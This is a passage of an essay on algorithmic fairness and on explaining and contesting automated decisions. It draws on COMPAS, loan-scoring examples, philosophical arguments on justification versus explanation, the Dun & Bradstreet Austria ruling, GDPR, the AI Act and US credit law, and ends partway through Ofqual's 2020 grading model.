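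In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 defendants have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, at a precision of 0.6 | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
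| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 0.40 | 120 / 700 = 0.17 |

The tool correctly flags more people in the group with the higher base rate. If its precision is the same for both groups, it therefore also wrongly flags more people in that group, out of a smaller number who will not reoffend.

The tool could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 280 people in the group with the lower base rate. But its precision in that group would fall to 180 / 460 = 0.39, and a judge would have to read the same rating differently for each group. If the tool instead used a higher threshold for the other group, it would wrongly flag fewer people who won't reoffend, but would miss more who will.

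In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable as long as precision was equal. The imbalance is still harmful. If a high rating in the example adds ten months to a sentence, people who will not reoffend serve an average of 10 × (0.40 − 0.17) = 2.3 months more in one group than in the other. Kroll adds that Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rates as high risk have to post bail more often, which can make it harder for them to defend themselves.

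*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* notes that a bank's error rates also generally differ between groups, even if it uses one threshold for everybody. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why repayment rates are not a reliable test of equal treatment either. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with more than a 0.70 chance of repaying. In one group, half the borrowers have a 0.75 chance and half have a 0.95 chance, while in another they all have a 0.75 chance. The repayment rates are 85% and 75%, so the bank appears to have demanded more of the first group, though it applied the same threshold to both.

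Equalising outcomes can also harm the group it is meant to help. Kroll considers a credit score that underrates a minority group. If the lender raises the score of everyone in that group, it may lend to members who can't repay, and they end up worse off when they default.

### Whether the base rates are right

The argument from base rates depends on those rates being correct. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The extra reoffenders inflated Northpointe's measure, the precision of a high rating, but hardly affected ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not reoffend.

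A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a crime, and police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. The arrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly would rate the first group as riskier, although the same share of each group commits a crime. Comparing the model with other tools may not reveal the problem because, as Jacobs and Wallach point out, tools that all rely on arrests will tend to give similar results.

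Both sides' figures can therefore be correct and still misrepresent who commits crimes. How much they do so in Broward County depends on how policing differed between the groups, which cannot be determined from arrest records alone.

### What a disparity shows about one person

Suppose the bank refuses 40% of the women who would have repaid and 17% of the men who would have repaid. That difference would be a good reason to investigate the bank, and perhaps to make it disclose more about its model. It would not show that our applicant's refusal was wrong, because these rates, like the bank's overall error rate, do not identify which decisions were mistakes. A man the bank wrongly refused would have as good a complaint about his own case as a woman it wrongly refused, even though the rate for men is lower.

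A disparity can have several causes. Women may repay less often in the bank's data, the target may misrepresent their ability to pay, or the bank may have too little data on them. The bank may also hold women to a stricter threshold. If it required 0.70 from women and 0.60 from men, the applicant, who scored 0.64, could fairly say that a man with her score would have got the loan. She couldn't say this if the scores were accurate and the bank used one threshold, because a man with her score would have been refused too.

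She might reply that an unfair rule makes every decision under it unfair. That may justify replacing the rule, but the new rule might still refuse her, for instance if its threshold were 0.66. To show that her own refusal was wrong, she needs to say what a fair rule would have decided. This is easier for the patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, because ranking everyone by illness instead of cost shows which of them would have been selected.

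### Judging designers by their own aims

All these verdicts depend on a norm that somebody has to choose. One option is to hold organisations to the aims they set themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues favour this because most disputes about algorithmic decisions never reach a court, so the person affected has to persuade the organisation, which cannot easily reject its own principles.

Kroll argues that others can judge a system by its purpose and requirements, because people chose them. Kroll does not accept unforeseeable effects as an excuse for avoiding responsibility. Doctors cannot foresee every result of a treatment either, and we still hold them to a standard of care.

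The health care study shows how effective this approach can be. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm with the stated goal of predicting health needs failed to do so for many Black patients. The manufacturer began working with them on a better target, and they did not have to persuade it to adopt a new theory of justice first.

The weakness of this approach is that it favours organisations with narrow aims. If the manufacturer had promised only to predict costs, its algorithm would have fulfilled that promise. Similarly, if our bank aims only to make a profit, we cannot use that aim to criticise its threshold of 0.70, however much a loan is worth to the applicant.

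Freiesleben and colleagues recognise this limit and accept that others may dispute a decision-maker's norms. Someone might argue that a school should not punish students at all for using AI, or that its threshold for accusing them puts too many innocent students at risk. Kroll also wants reviewers to ask who set a system's requirements and whether its designers were trying to solve the right problem.

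Jacobs and Wallach make the strongest case for judging a system's aims. They argue that people should not use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. They see the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about what fairness requires, and object that arguing in formulas hides the choice from the people it affects most. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

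But people have disagreed about fairness for thousands of years, and an organisation could reasonably object if its critics chose a standard only after seeing the result. It makes sense to start with the organisation's own aims, because it can't easily dispute a failure to meet them. If it has met them, critics have to argue that the aims themselves are wrong. Refusing our applicant at 0.64 serves the bank's aim of making a profit, so she has to show that a lender ought to give weight to what the loan would do for her.

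## Whether judging an outcome requires explaining it

The applicant doesn't need to know why the model gave her 0.64 to argue that a lender should care what a loan would do for her. Some philosophers think that every good objection to a decision can be made without an explanation. On their view, people should ask whether the decision is right, and how a machine reached it hardly matters. Others reply that some decisions are wrong because of the reason behind them, and that nobody can discover this without an explanation.

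### Motivating and normative reasons

The argument starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* moves somebody to do something, while a *normative reason* counts in favour of doing it, whether or not it moves anyone. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This reason explains his donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

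A person can also do something for a bad reason when there are good reasons to do it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a chess player who makes a move because it makes the board look more balanced. The move happens to be the best one available, but the player would still be a poor source of advice about the next one.

A loan model has no motives. Whatever in the applicant's file and in the model produced the 0.64 takes their place. An explanation tries to state what that was, while a justification gives normative reasons for refusing her. The argument for keeping the two apart is short:

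1. An explanation of the refusal states what produced it.
2. Normative reasons make the refusal right or wrong, such as her chance of repaying and what a loan would be worth to her.
3. Those reasons can hold whatever produced the refusal.
4. An explanation alone therefore cannot show whether the refusal was right.

This much is hard to dispute, but Babic and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion, that people can judge a decision without any explanation of it. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing about how a decision was made affects whether it is right. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

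### An appeal court for algorithms

Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, readable algorithm that ranks patients waiting for an organ. It weighs the accepted medical factors properly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Everyone can see how it works and trusts it less as a result, so understanding a system is not enough for trusting it. But the example also supports the case for explanation, because people found the rule about cars by reading the algorithm. If the algorithm were a black box, the hospital could tell a driver that the patients ahead of him were sicker, which might well be true, and he would never learn about the rule.

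Their model for judging algorithms is the appeal court. In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are legally sound, without trying to work out his real motives. A ruling by a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police still stands if his written reasons support it. By analogy, the bank could justify refusing our applicant by showing that her income and debts do not support a loan of this size, even if the model relied on something else.

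In a footnote, they allow an exception for extreme cases and say that evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. This is a significant concession, because a bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, and the bribe would be irrelevant if only the quality of the opinion mattered. Appeal judges can ignore motives in ordinary cases because they presume that the trial judge was honestly trying to apply the law, but nobody is entitled to presume the equivalent about an untested model.

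Babic and colleagues call a system *justifiable* if somebody can give an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes expected benefits and harms among people. Here, an outcome is wrong if it violates an ethical norm. Their example is a queue of 100 people waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and otherwise healthy, and fifty are White, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the White patients first, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. It is hard to see how anyone could justify his place by need, likely benefit or fairness.

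Babic and colleagues then consider a possible defence, that the hospital drew lots. Some people would accept any order that a fair lottery produced. The chance of a lottery producing this particular order is about 1 in 10²⁹, so the hospital would need excellent evidence that it held one. They do not decide whether a justification should rest on the procedure, the results or both, and expect the answer to vary. Drawing lots might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not normally for organs. If procedure can matter, one of two identical queues may be just and the other unjust, and the only way to tell is to find out how each came about.

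In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses more illness among Black patients. To justify the policy, the hospital has to know why the difference arose, but it does not need to explain each patient's score.

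### Publishing the aims and the tests

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, look for the justification in the system as a whole. They object that a counterfactual such as "You would have been approved with an income of $34,000" takes for granted that lenders should judge people by income in the first place. What the public needs is enough information to debate that. They call this *design publicity* and divide it into four parts, which they illustrate with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists:

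- *Value transparency* covers the aims and the moral limits, such as preventing an attack without discriminating between groups of fans.
- *Translation transparency* covers how the designers turned those aims into numbers. They might count turning away an innocent fan as exactly as bad as admitting a terrorist, and define fairness as equal error rates for each race and sex.
- *Performance transparency* covers how well the system meets the aims, and on what test data.
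- *Consistency transparency* is proof that the stadium applies the same rule to everybody. The cryptographic methods that Kroll and colleagues proposed could supply it.

Critics can attack each part. A security expert will object that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan, and the stadium will have to defend its choice.

Kroll also wanted organisations to state their aims and tests. Loi and colleagues go further and judge individual decisions, using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that if just institutions are run impartially, whatever shares people end up with are just. They argue similarly that if the bank's aims are good, its model serves them well enough and it applies the same rule to everyone, every refusal is justified, even when the applicant would have repaid.

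A loan applicant may ask why the bank can't make an exception for her. Loi and colleagues answer with the example of a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery, until an official recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment. An exception for him alone is unfair to everyone else, and if everyone who asked got one, the lottery would no longer serve its purpose. For the same reason, they worry about models that change between applicants. A lender that retrains its model should announce the change and show that the improvement justifies the inconsistency.

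This is a good reply to somebody whose only complaint is that the refusal was wrong by the facts, because lenders cannot see the future and will all make such mistakes. But if the refusal was wrong by the evidence, for example because the bank applied its rule to another woman's default, then the refusal should not stand just because the rule is excellent.

### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers ask for even less. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) reviews several of their arguments. Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that the drugs helped, and London thinks medical AI should likewise require proof that it works, not an explanation of how. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma rely on *reliabilism*, the theory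 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot give reasons for it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation leads to a regress. If a tool indicates that the model relied on income, somebody has to explain why the tool is right, and then why that second explanation is right. Buijsman replies that the regress stops early for some tools. A counterfactual, for example, correctly identifies a change that would alter the output, even though it leaves the rest of the model opaque.

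Buijsman replies to London that aspirin does not make decisions. A doctor who prescribes it can explain that the patient has a headache and that aspirin has relieved headaches in trials. A diagnosis or a loan refusal is more like the doctor's decision to prescribe aspirin than like the aspirin itself.

Robbins objects more directly. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asked why, nobody would accept the answer that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it. A surgeon's good record makes it likely that a given decision was right, but it cannot outweigh plain evidence that the decision was wrong.

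Other defenders of justifiability would have a second AI write an argument for each decision, whether or not the argument describes how the first AI reached it. Suppose model A makes the right decision in 99% of cases but gives no arguments, while model B is right in 80% and always gives an argument. A refuses our applicant, and B would lend to her. These philosophers deny that the bank should automatically follow A, because B's argument may reveal something A got wrong.

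If the models' mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 206 of every 1,000 applicants, and A will be right about 198 of those and B about 8. Suppose a loan officer finds B's arguments convincing 90% of the time when B is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. B will then convince her about 67 times but be right in only 7 of those cases. She would do better to ignore B unless its argument rests on something she can check. If B's argument is that the default on file belongs to a woman with a different date of birth, and the credit bureau confirms this, she can side with B regardless of A's record.

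The reliability view is strongest when "wrong" means factually wrong and the bank is choosing between whole systems. Model B is useful for finding decisions that are wrong given the evidence. Babic and colleagues are sceptical about leaving justification to a machine, arguing that facts about the world, or about what most people prefer, cannot settle which moral principle should come first.

### Robbins's catch-22

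Robbins also rejects the demand that AI always be explainable, but for a different reason. What needs an explanation, on this account, is a decision and not the person or machine that makes it. A girl who hits her brother owes an explanation, but she owes none if she suddenly starts to dance. An algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest does not owe one either. It is right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and it only alerts the operator, who still handles the call. (Robbins concedes a worry that operators may come to assume that all is well when it stays silent.)

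A loan refusal, by contrast, does need an explanation, and it must name the considerations that actually contributed. Robbins therefore disagrees with Babic and colleagues about the cases that matter most, even though they cite the argument with approval. Robbins concludes that lenders should not use machine learning for such decisions at all, because of a catch:

1. An explanation is useful to a loan officer only if she knows which considerations are acceptable.
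2. If she knows that, the bank can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
3. The bank then has no need for machine learning.

The second step is the weak one. Babic and colleagues observe that a law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, and still not know how to combine the two to pick the best students. Buijsman adds that most of us can recognise a good driver but could not write down the rules for driving. Similarly, a bank can be sure that it should consider income and not height, and let an algorithm work out how much income should count. An explanation would then help the bank check that the algorithm had not used height.

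### Wrongs that lie in the reason

Suppose the bank's model has learned to give low scores to people of the applicant's ethnic group, whatever their finances. Her debts alone would have justified refusing her, and she would have defaulted. The refusal is right by the specification, the facts and the evidence. Many people would still say the bank wronged her, because it turned her down for her ethnicity.

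Robbins gives a similar case from criminal justice. An algorithm correctly labels a man as dangerous, but does so because of his race. A judge who learned this ought to reject the algorithm's advice.

Cases like these are the best evidence against the premise that a decision's origins do not matter. The bank has broken a norm about reasons, which forbids refusing people because of their ethnicity. A letter listing the applicant's debts cannot show that the bank obeyed this norm, because the letter would be the same if the model had ignored her debts.

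Defenders of justifiability can answer that comparing a bank's justifications will reveal that it discriminates. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, explaining that it requires 720, but lends to White applicants who score 660 or more. Either requirement is reasonable on its own, so nobody who reads a single decision letter will notice the discrimination, but an auditor who compares the letters will.

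This works when the bank has many comparable applicants and its letters state the thresholds. It does not settle whether a Black applicant with a score of 640, whom the bank would have refused under either threshold, has a complaint. She has one if she was entitled to be judged by the same rule as everyone else, but not if only the result matters.

When ethnicity is one of the model's inputs, a quicker test is to change that entry and run the model again. Dancy (2023) recommends this sort of method in *Transparency*. Dancy argues that to justify using an algorithm, we always need to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, we also need to know which facts influenced the prediction. We can find that out by adjusting the inputs, without analyzing the code.

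Changing an input and observing the output produces a counterfactual explanation, so Dancy's position lies between the two camps, and their dispute is smaller than it first appears. Babic and colleagues direct most of their criticism at LIME and SHAP, which they regard as rationalisations after the fact. That criticism does not apply to rerunning the bank's own model. The applicant needs to know whether her ethnicity made a difference, and hardly anyone on the other side thinks she also needs to see millions of weights.

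The test result still requires interpretation. Loi and colleagues point out that a model without an entry for race can discriminate through postcodes, in which case the test has no race entry to change. They also note that a model may use race to make its errors more equal between groups. The test would then show that race made a difference, and a reader could easily mistake this safeguard for prejudice.

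Using ethnicity may even lead to good advice. Defenders of justifiability describe a man with late-stage cancer whose doctor consults an AI, which recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, partly because of the man's ethnic group. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite, and shared meals matter so much in his culture that he would not want to live without them. The recommendation is right for him, and learning about the role of his ethnicity would not help him see why. But he can compare the advice with his own values and refuse it. The loan applicant has no such choice when she is turned down, so she has more reason to care how the decision was made.

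### Being right by luck

A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day. Someone who happens to look at it at one of those moments has a true belief about the time but does not know the time. Philosophers call such a belief *unsafe* because it could easily have been false.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply this idea to a doctor who uses an opaque AI to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The AI correctly predicts that it will, and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable. But AI systems sometimes malfunction, and the doctor has no way to check whether this one has. They argue that, with so much at stake, the doctor is lucky to be right and does not know that the cancer will return. Their objection is that the doctor has too little evidence for the prediction, even though it is true.

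A reliabilist could reply that frequent testing for malfunctions would make the belief safe without explaining anything. Maya Krishnan, whose arguments Buijsman also discusses, doubts that most of the purposes people give for explanation require it, since other tools can often serve them. For example, software can flag unusual patients, for whom a model is more likely to be wrong. Buijsman agrees that this helps but notes that it does not distinguish the unusual cases the model handled sensibly from those it got badly wrong.

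The problem becomes practical when a person's judgment differs from a model's recommendation. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* that someone who decides with the help of an AI can be responsible for the decision only if she has an explanation of its recommendation available. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve our applicant, but the model recommends refusing her. If the officer doesn't know why, she can only follow or overrule the model blindly, and it seems unfair to blame her for either.

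The loan officer would like to know whether the model has picked up something that she missed. One view is that she needs good reasons for or against the loan, whether or not the model used them. But such reasons may not tell her what she missed, because a reason can be found to reject almost any applicant. If she hears that this applicant's debts are high, and she has already taken that into account, she has learned nothing.

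Krishnan suggests finding out which features the model tracks. If the officer and the model use different information and agree, each confirms the other, whereas agreement based on the same information is weaker support. This is sensible, but it requires knowing something about what produced the output. Buijsman adds that knowing the features may not be enough when the officer and the model use the same ones and still disagree, because someone then has to judge which of them used the features better.

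### Contesting a decision and planning for the next one

Selbst and Barocas list contesting decisions and planning ahead among the purposes of explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (Kate Vredenburgh, 2022) bases that right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", their ability to represent and pursue their own interests when institutions make decisions about them.

Defenders of justifiability reply that a decision deserves a challenge only if it fails some standard, and that a justification reveals whether it does. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example which suggests that challenges often begin earlier, when people learn the reasons for a decision. A man asks why a bank refused him and learns that it considers applicants with more than two recent defaults highly likely to default again. He answers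 that a short-term health problem caused his defaults and that he has repaid all his debts on time since then. The system responds that its general rule may not fit his case and offers a review. He could not have made this argument without knowing that the defaults counted against him.

According to Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation should make its recipient understand, and a justification should make the decision acceptable to its recipient. These definitions are useful for designing a conversation with an applicant, but the applicant's acceptance is a poor test of whether a refusal was right. Babic and colleagues warn that a justification can placate people and suppress criticism.

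Planning has little to do with whether the refusal was wrong, since even an applicant who accepts it may want to know how to get a loan next year. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that it refused her because she has no savings, which many careful lenders would consider a good reason. If the model does not use savings, she could save for two years and still score 0.64.

Defenders of justifiability can reply that when a bank's loan officer makes the decision, she reads the arguments and acts on the good ones, so an applicant who meets reasonable standards will get her loan whatever the model computes. That may be true if the officer really does decide. But if the software refuses everyone who scores below 0.70, the applicant has to satisfy the actual model, and only an explanation of the model will help her do that.

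### Whether we ask as much of people

Judges and loan officers do not hand over a complete account of what went on in their heads. Zerilli and three colleagues asked in 2019 whether people who demand one from algorithms are applying a double standard, and Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* develops the argument:

1. The human brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network.
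2. We accept a person's decision if she gives good reasons for it in everyday terms, such as what she believed and wanted.
3. A machine that takes over her job should, unless there is some special reason, face the same standard.
4. Reasons of the same kind should therefore usually be enough for judging a machine's decision.

Zerilli imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Scans of the councillors' brains from the days before the vote would be far less useful than knowing that most of them wanted to protect the local parks and believed tall buildings would spoil them.

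This argument supports giving less detailed explanations, but not omitting them. Zerilli requires the stated reasons to track the system's behaviour well enough that someone who knows them can predict its outputs much better than by chance. Reasons that could justify the decision but played no part in it would fail this test. A few reasons can be enough, however. Researchers could predict the scores of one risk assessment tool from a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, although the tool used 137 variables. And if a tool associated criminality with being Hispanic and having a sibling convicted for union picketing, Zerilli thinks knowing this would be enough to mount a legal case against a high risk score it produced.

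There are also reasons to expect more from machines than from people. A bank can test in seconds whether its model's decision would change if the applicant had a different skin colour. A judge can't be tested this way, because the defendant's skin colour can't be changed and the judge would remember the first hearing. One model may also decide a hundred thousand applications, so a bad reason does more damage there than when a single loan officer relies on it.

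Zerilli suggests that a simple predictive model has an advantage over people because it cannot lie about its motives. That is fair for a model that only produces a score, but it does not apply to language models that write out their reasons, because their text may leave out what changed the answer.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

One side assumes that people will spot a bad decision once they see what produced it, while the other assumes that a bad decision will come with a bad argument, which people will see through. Buijsman suspects that whether understanding an output makes people better at finding mistakes is partly an empirical question, and several experiments bear on it.

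Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw an equivalent black box. The models also differed in how many features they displayed. Participants who could see the calculations of a model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the calculations made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

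In the same year, Bansal and colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

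Those experiments used older systems, whose explanations were mostly weights, highlighted words or short texts. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the fluent explanations that chatbots write in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In an experiment with 308 people answering factual questions, explanations again increased reliance on both the chatbot's correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the chatbot provided sources.

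These results give reason to doubt that an explanation alone will help a loan officer find the refusals that are wrong on the facts. The same doubt applies to justifications written by an AI. People seem to notice some bad arguments, since contradictions made them more careful, but a wrong answer with a smooth argument persuaded them more than a wrong answer with no argument.

None of the three experiments tested whether explanations reveal improper reasons. Participants had to judge whether a price or an answer was correct, which is difficult even for someone who knows how the model works. A loan officer has an easier task if she learns that an applicant's score would have risen from 0.64 to 0.74 had the applicant belonged to another ethnic group. She can ask the bank to investigate without first working out whether the applicant would have repaid.

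## Who decides what counts as wrong: law, appeals and the burden of proof

An applicant who finds a fault in the decision to refuse her still needs someone who will hear her complaint and can act on it. Legislatures, regulators and courts decide which complaints people may bring, and therefore which of the four senses of "wrong" count. If people may appeal only against clerical mistakes, for example, an unfair or badly supported decision can stand.

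### A phone contract in Vienna

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, considered a refusal much like our applicant's. A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

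The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The company supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

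CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said CK should also get a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, somebody with the right training could recalculate her score and check whether the company had treated her like everyone else.

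The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held that a company must explain in plain language "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, however complex the system is. Sending the person a complex algorithm or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, describes this kind of counterfactual explanation as a good method.

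Because of the word "actually", Dun & Bradstreet cannot comply by giving CK sensible reasons for the refusal if its system never used them. If the score it sent her differed from the score that led to the refusal, it must also explain the difference. Here the Court of Justice requires more than the philosophers who would accept any good justification for a decision.

The ruling also requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other customers' data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

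The Court's reason for all this was that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding why it was made. The Court did not decide whether CK was creditworthy or what would count as a successful challenge.

### What European and American law let people demand

If our applicant lived in Vienna and the bank's software refused her automatically, she could use the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles her to an explanation and a copy of her data, and Article 16 lets her have false data corrected. The copy would show the other woman's default even if the explanation did not mention it.

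Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The article does not set a standard for that review. One bank employee might confirm that 0.64 is below 0.70 and close the case, checking only whether the refusal followed the specification. Another might look at the applicant's rent receipts and ask whether the evidence supports a loan. A third might ask whether the threshold is fair. All three have reviewed the decision, but the applicant's chances depend heavily on which employee handles her case.

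Companies can also avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap, because it covers decisions that people base on a high-risk system's output. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it seriously affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation, since it applies only if EU law does not already provide one.

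Article 86 does not itself give her a right to have the decision reviewed or changed. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to connect explanation with review. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that explanations should help people recognise violations of their rights, so that they can complain effectively.

It is not entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need were late. For credit scoring, those rules now start on 2 December 2027, including the duties to keep technical files and logs and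 the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk.

A bank could argue that until then no credit model is legally "high-risk", so nobody can demand an explanation of one under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of systems, that credit scoring is on that list, and that legislators did not change the article's date when they changed the others. The applicant's reading fits the wording of the timetable better, but a court may have to settle this.

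The GDPR may also change, as the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed a proposal to weaken Article 22 and reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states dropped it. The consultancy usd expects agreement on the parts still under negotiation in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

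American law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must send an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

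The reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how much longer it should have been. It also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose our applicant's income of $30,000 is the average for all applicants, but those who only just passed earn $38,000 on average. Her notice may leave out income if the lender uses the first comparison, and may list it first if the lender uses the second.

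If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute anything false in it. The bureau must investigate, and must remove or correct any entry it cannot verify, so she does not have to prove that the default belongs to another woman. But the lender has no duty to reconsider its refusal after the correction, so she may have to apply again.

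The table shows what each law would give our applicant.

| Law | Records | Reasons | Review | Correction | What she can invoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 | Her personal data | Yes, for automated decisions | No | Of false data | Wrong by the evidence, if the data are false |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Through Article 15 | Yes, by a person | Only if the reviewer agrees | Any sense, but the article does not set a standard |
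| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes | No | No | None directly, though the reasons may reveal a breach of her rights |
| US credit laws | Her credit report | Principal reasons | No | Of the report | Wrong by the evidence, if the report is false, or by the norm, if the lender discriminated |

None of these laws entitles her to a loan on the ground that she would have repaid it, which is understandable, since nobody can establish that. They also do little for her if her only complaint is that the bank's threshold is too high. Outside credit, American law can offer even less. Cofone and Strandburg note that it forbids employers and landlords to rely on characteristics such as ethnicity, but does not require them to disclose their criteria.

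### How England graded pupils without exams

On 18 March 2020, the government cancelled exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic, including A-levels, which most universities use to choose students at 18. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade pupils, and that summer hundreds of thousands of them received grades from a procedure whose rule was public.

Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the school's pupils in that subject. It then used a statistical model. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, its 319-page report, describes the model in detail. Except in small classes, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get and assigned them in order of rank.

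Take a girl called Maya, whose teachers rank her fifth of 20 in chemistry and expect her to get an A. The school's results over the past three years determine how many pupils can have each grade.

| Grade | Past share | Grades available this year | Ranks that receive it | Teachers' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 15% | 3 | 2–4 | 6 |
| B | 30% | 6 | 5–10 | 7 |
| C | 30% | 6 | 11–16 | 4 |
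| D | 15% | 3 | 17–19 | 0 |
| E | 5% | 1 | 20 | 0 |

Only four pupils can get an A or better, so Maya gets a B. The pupil in last place gets an E, two grades below what the teachers expected, because one in twenty of the school's earlier pupils got an E.

The model adjusts these shares if this year's pupils did better or worse than their predecessors in the GCSE exams that pupils take at 16. In simplified form, the predicted share of a grade is

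*P* = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*).

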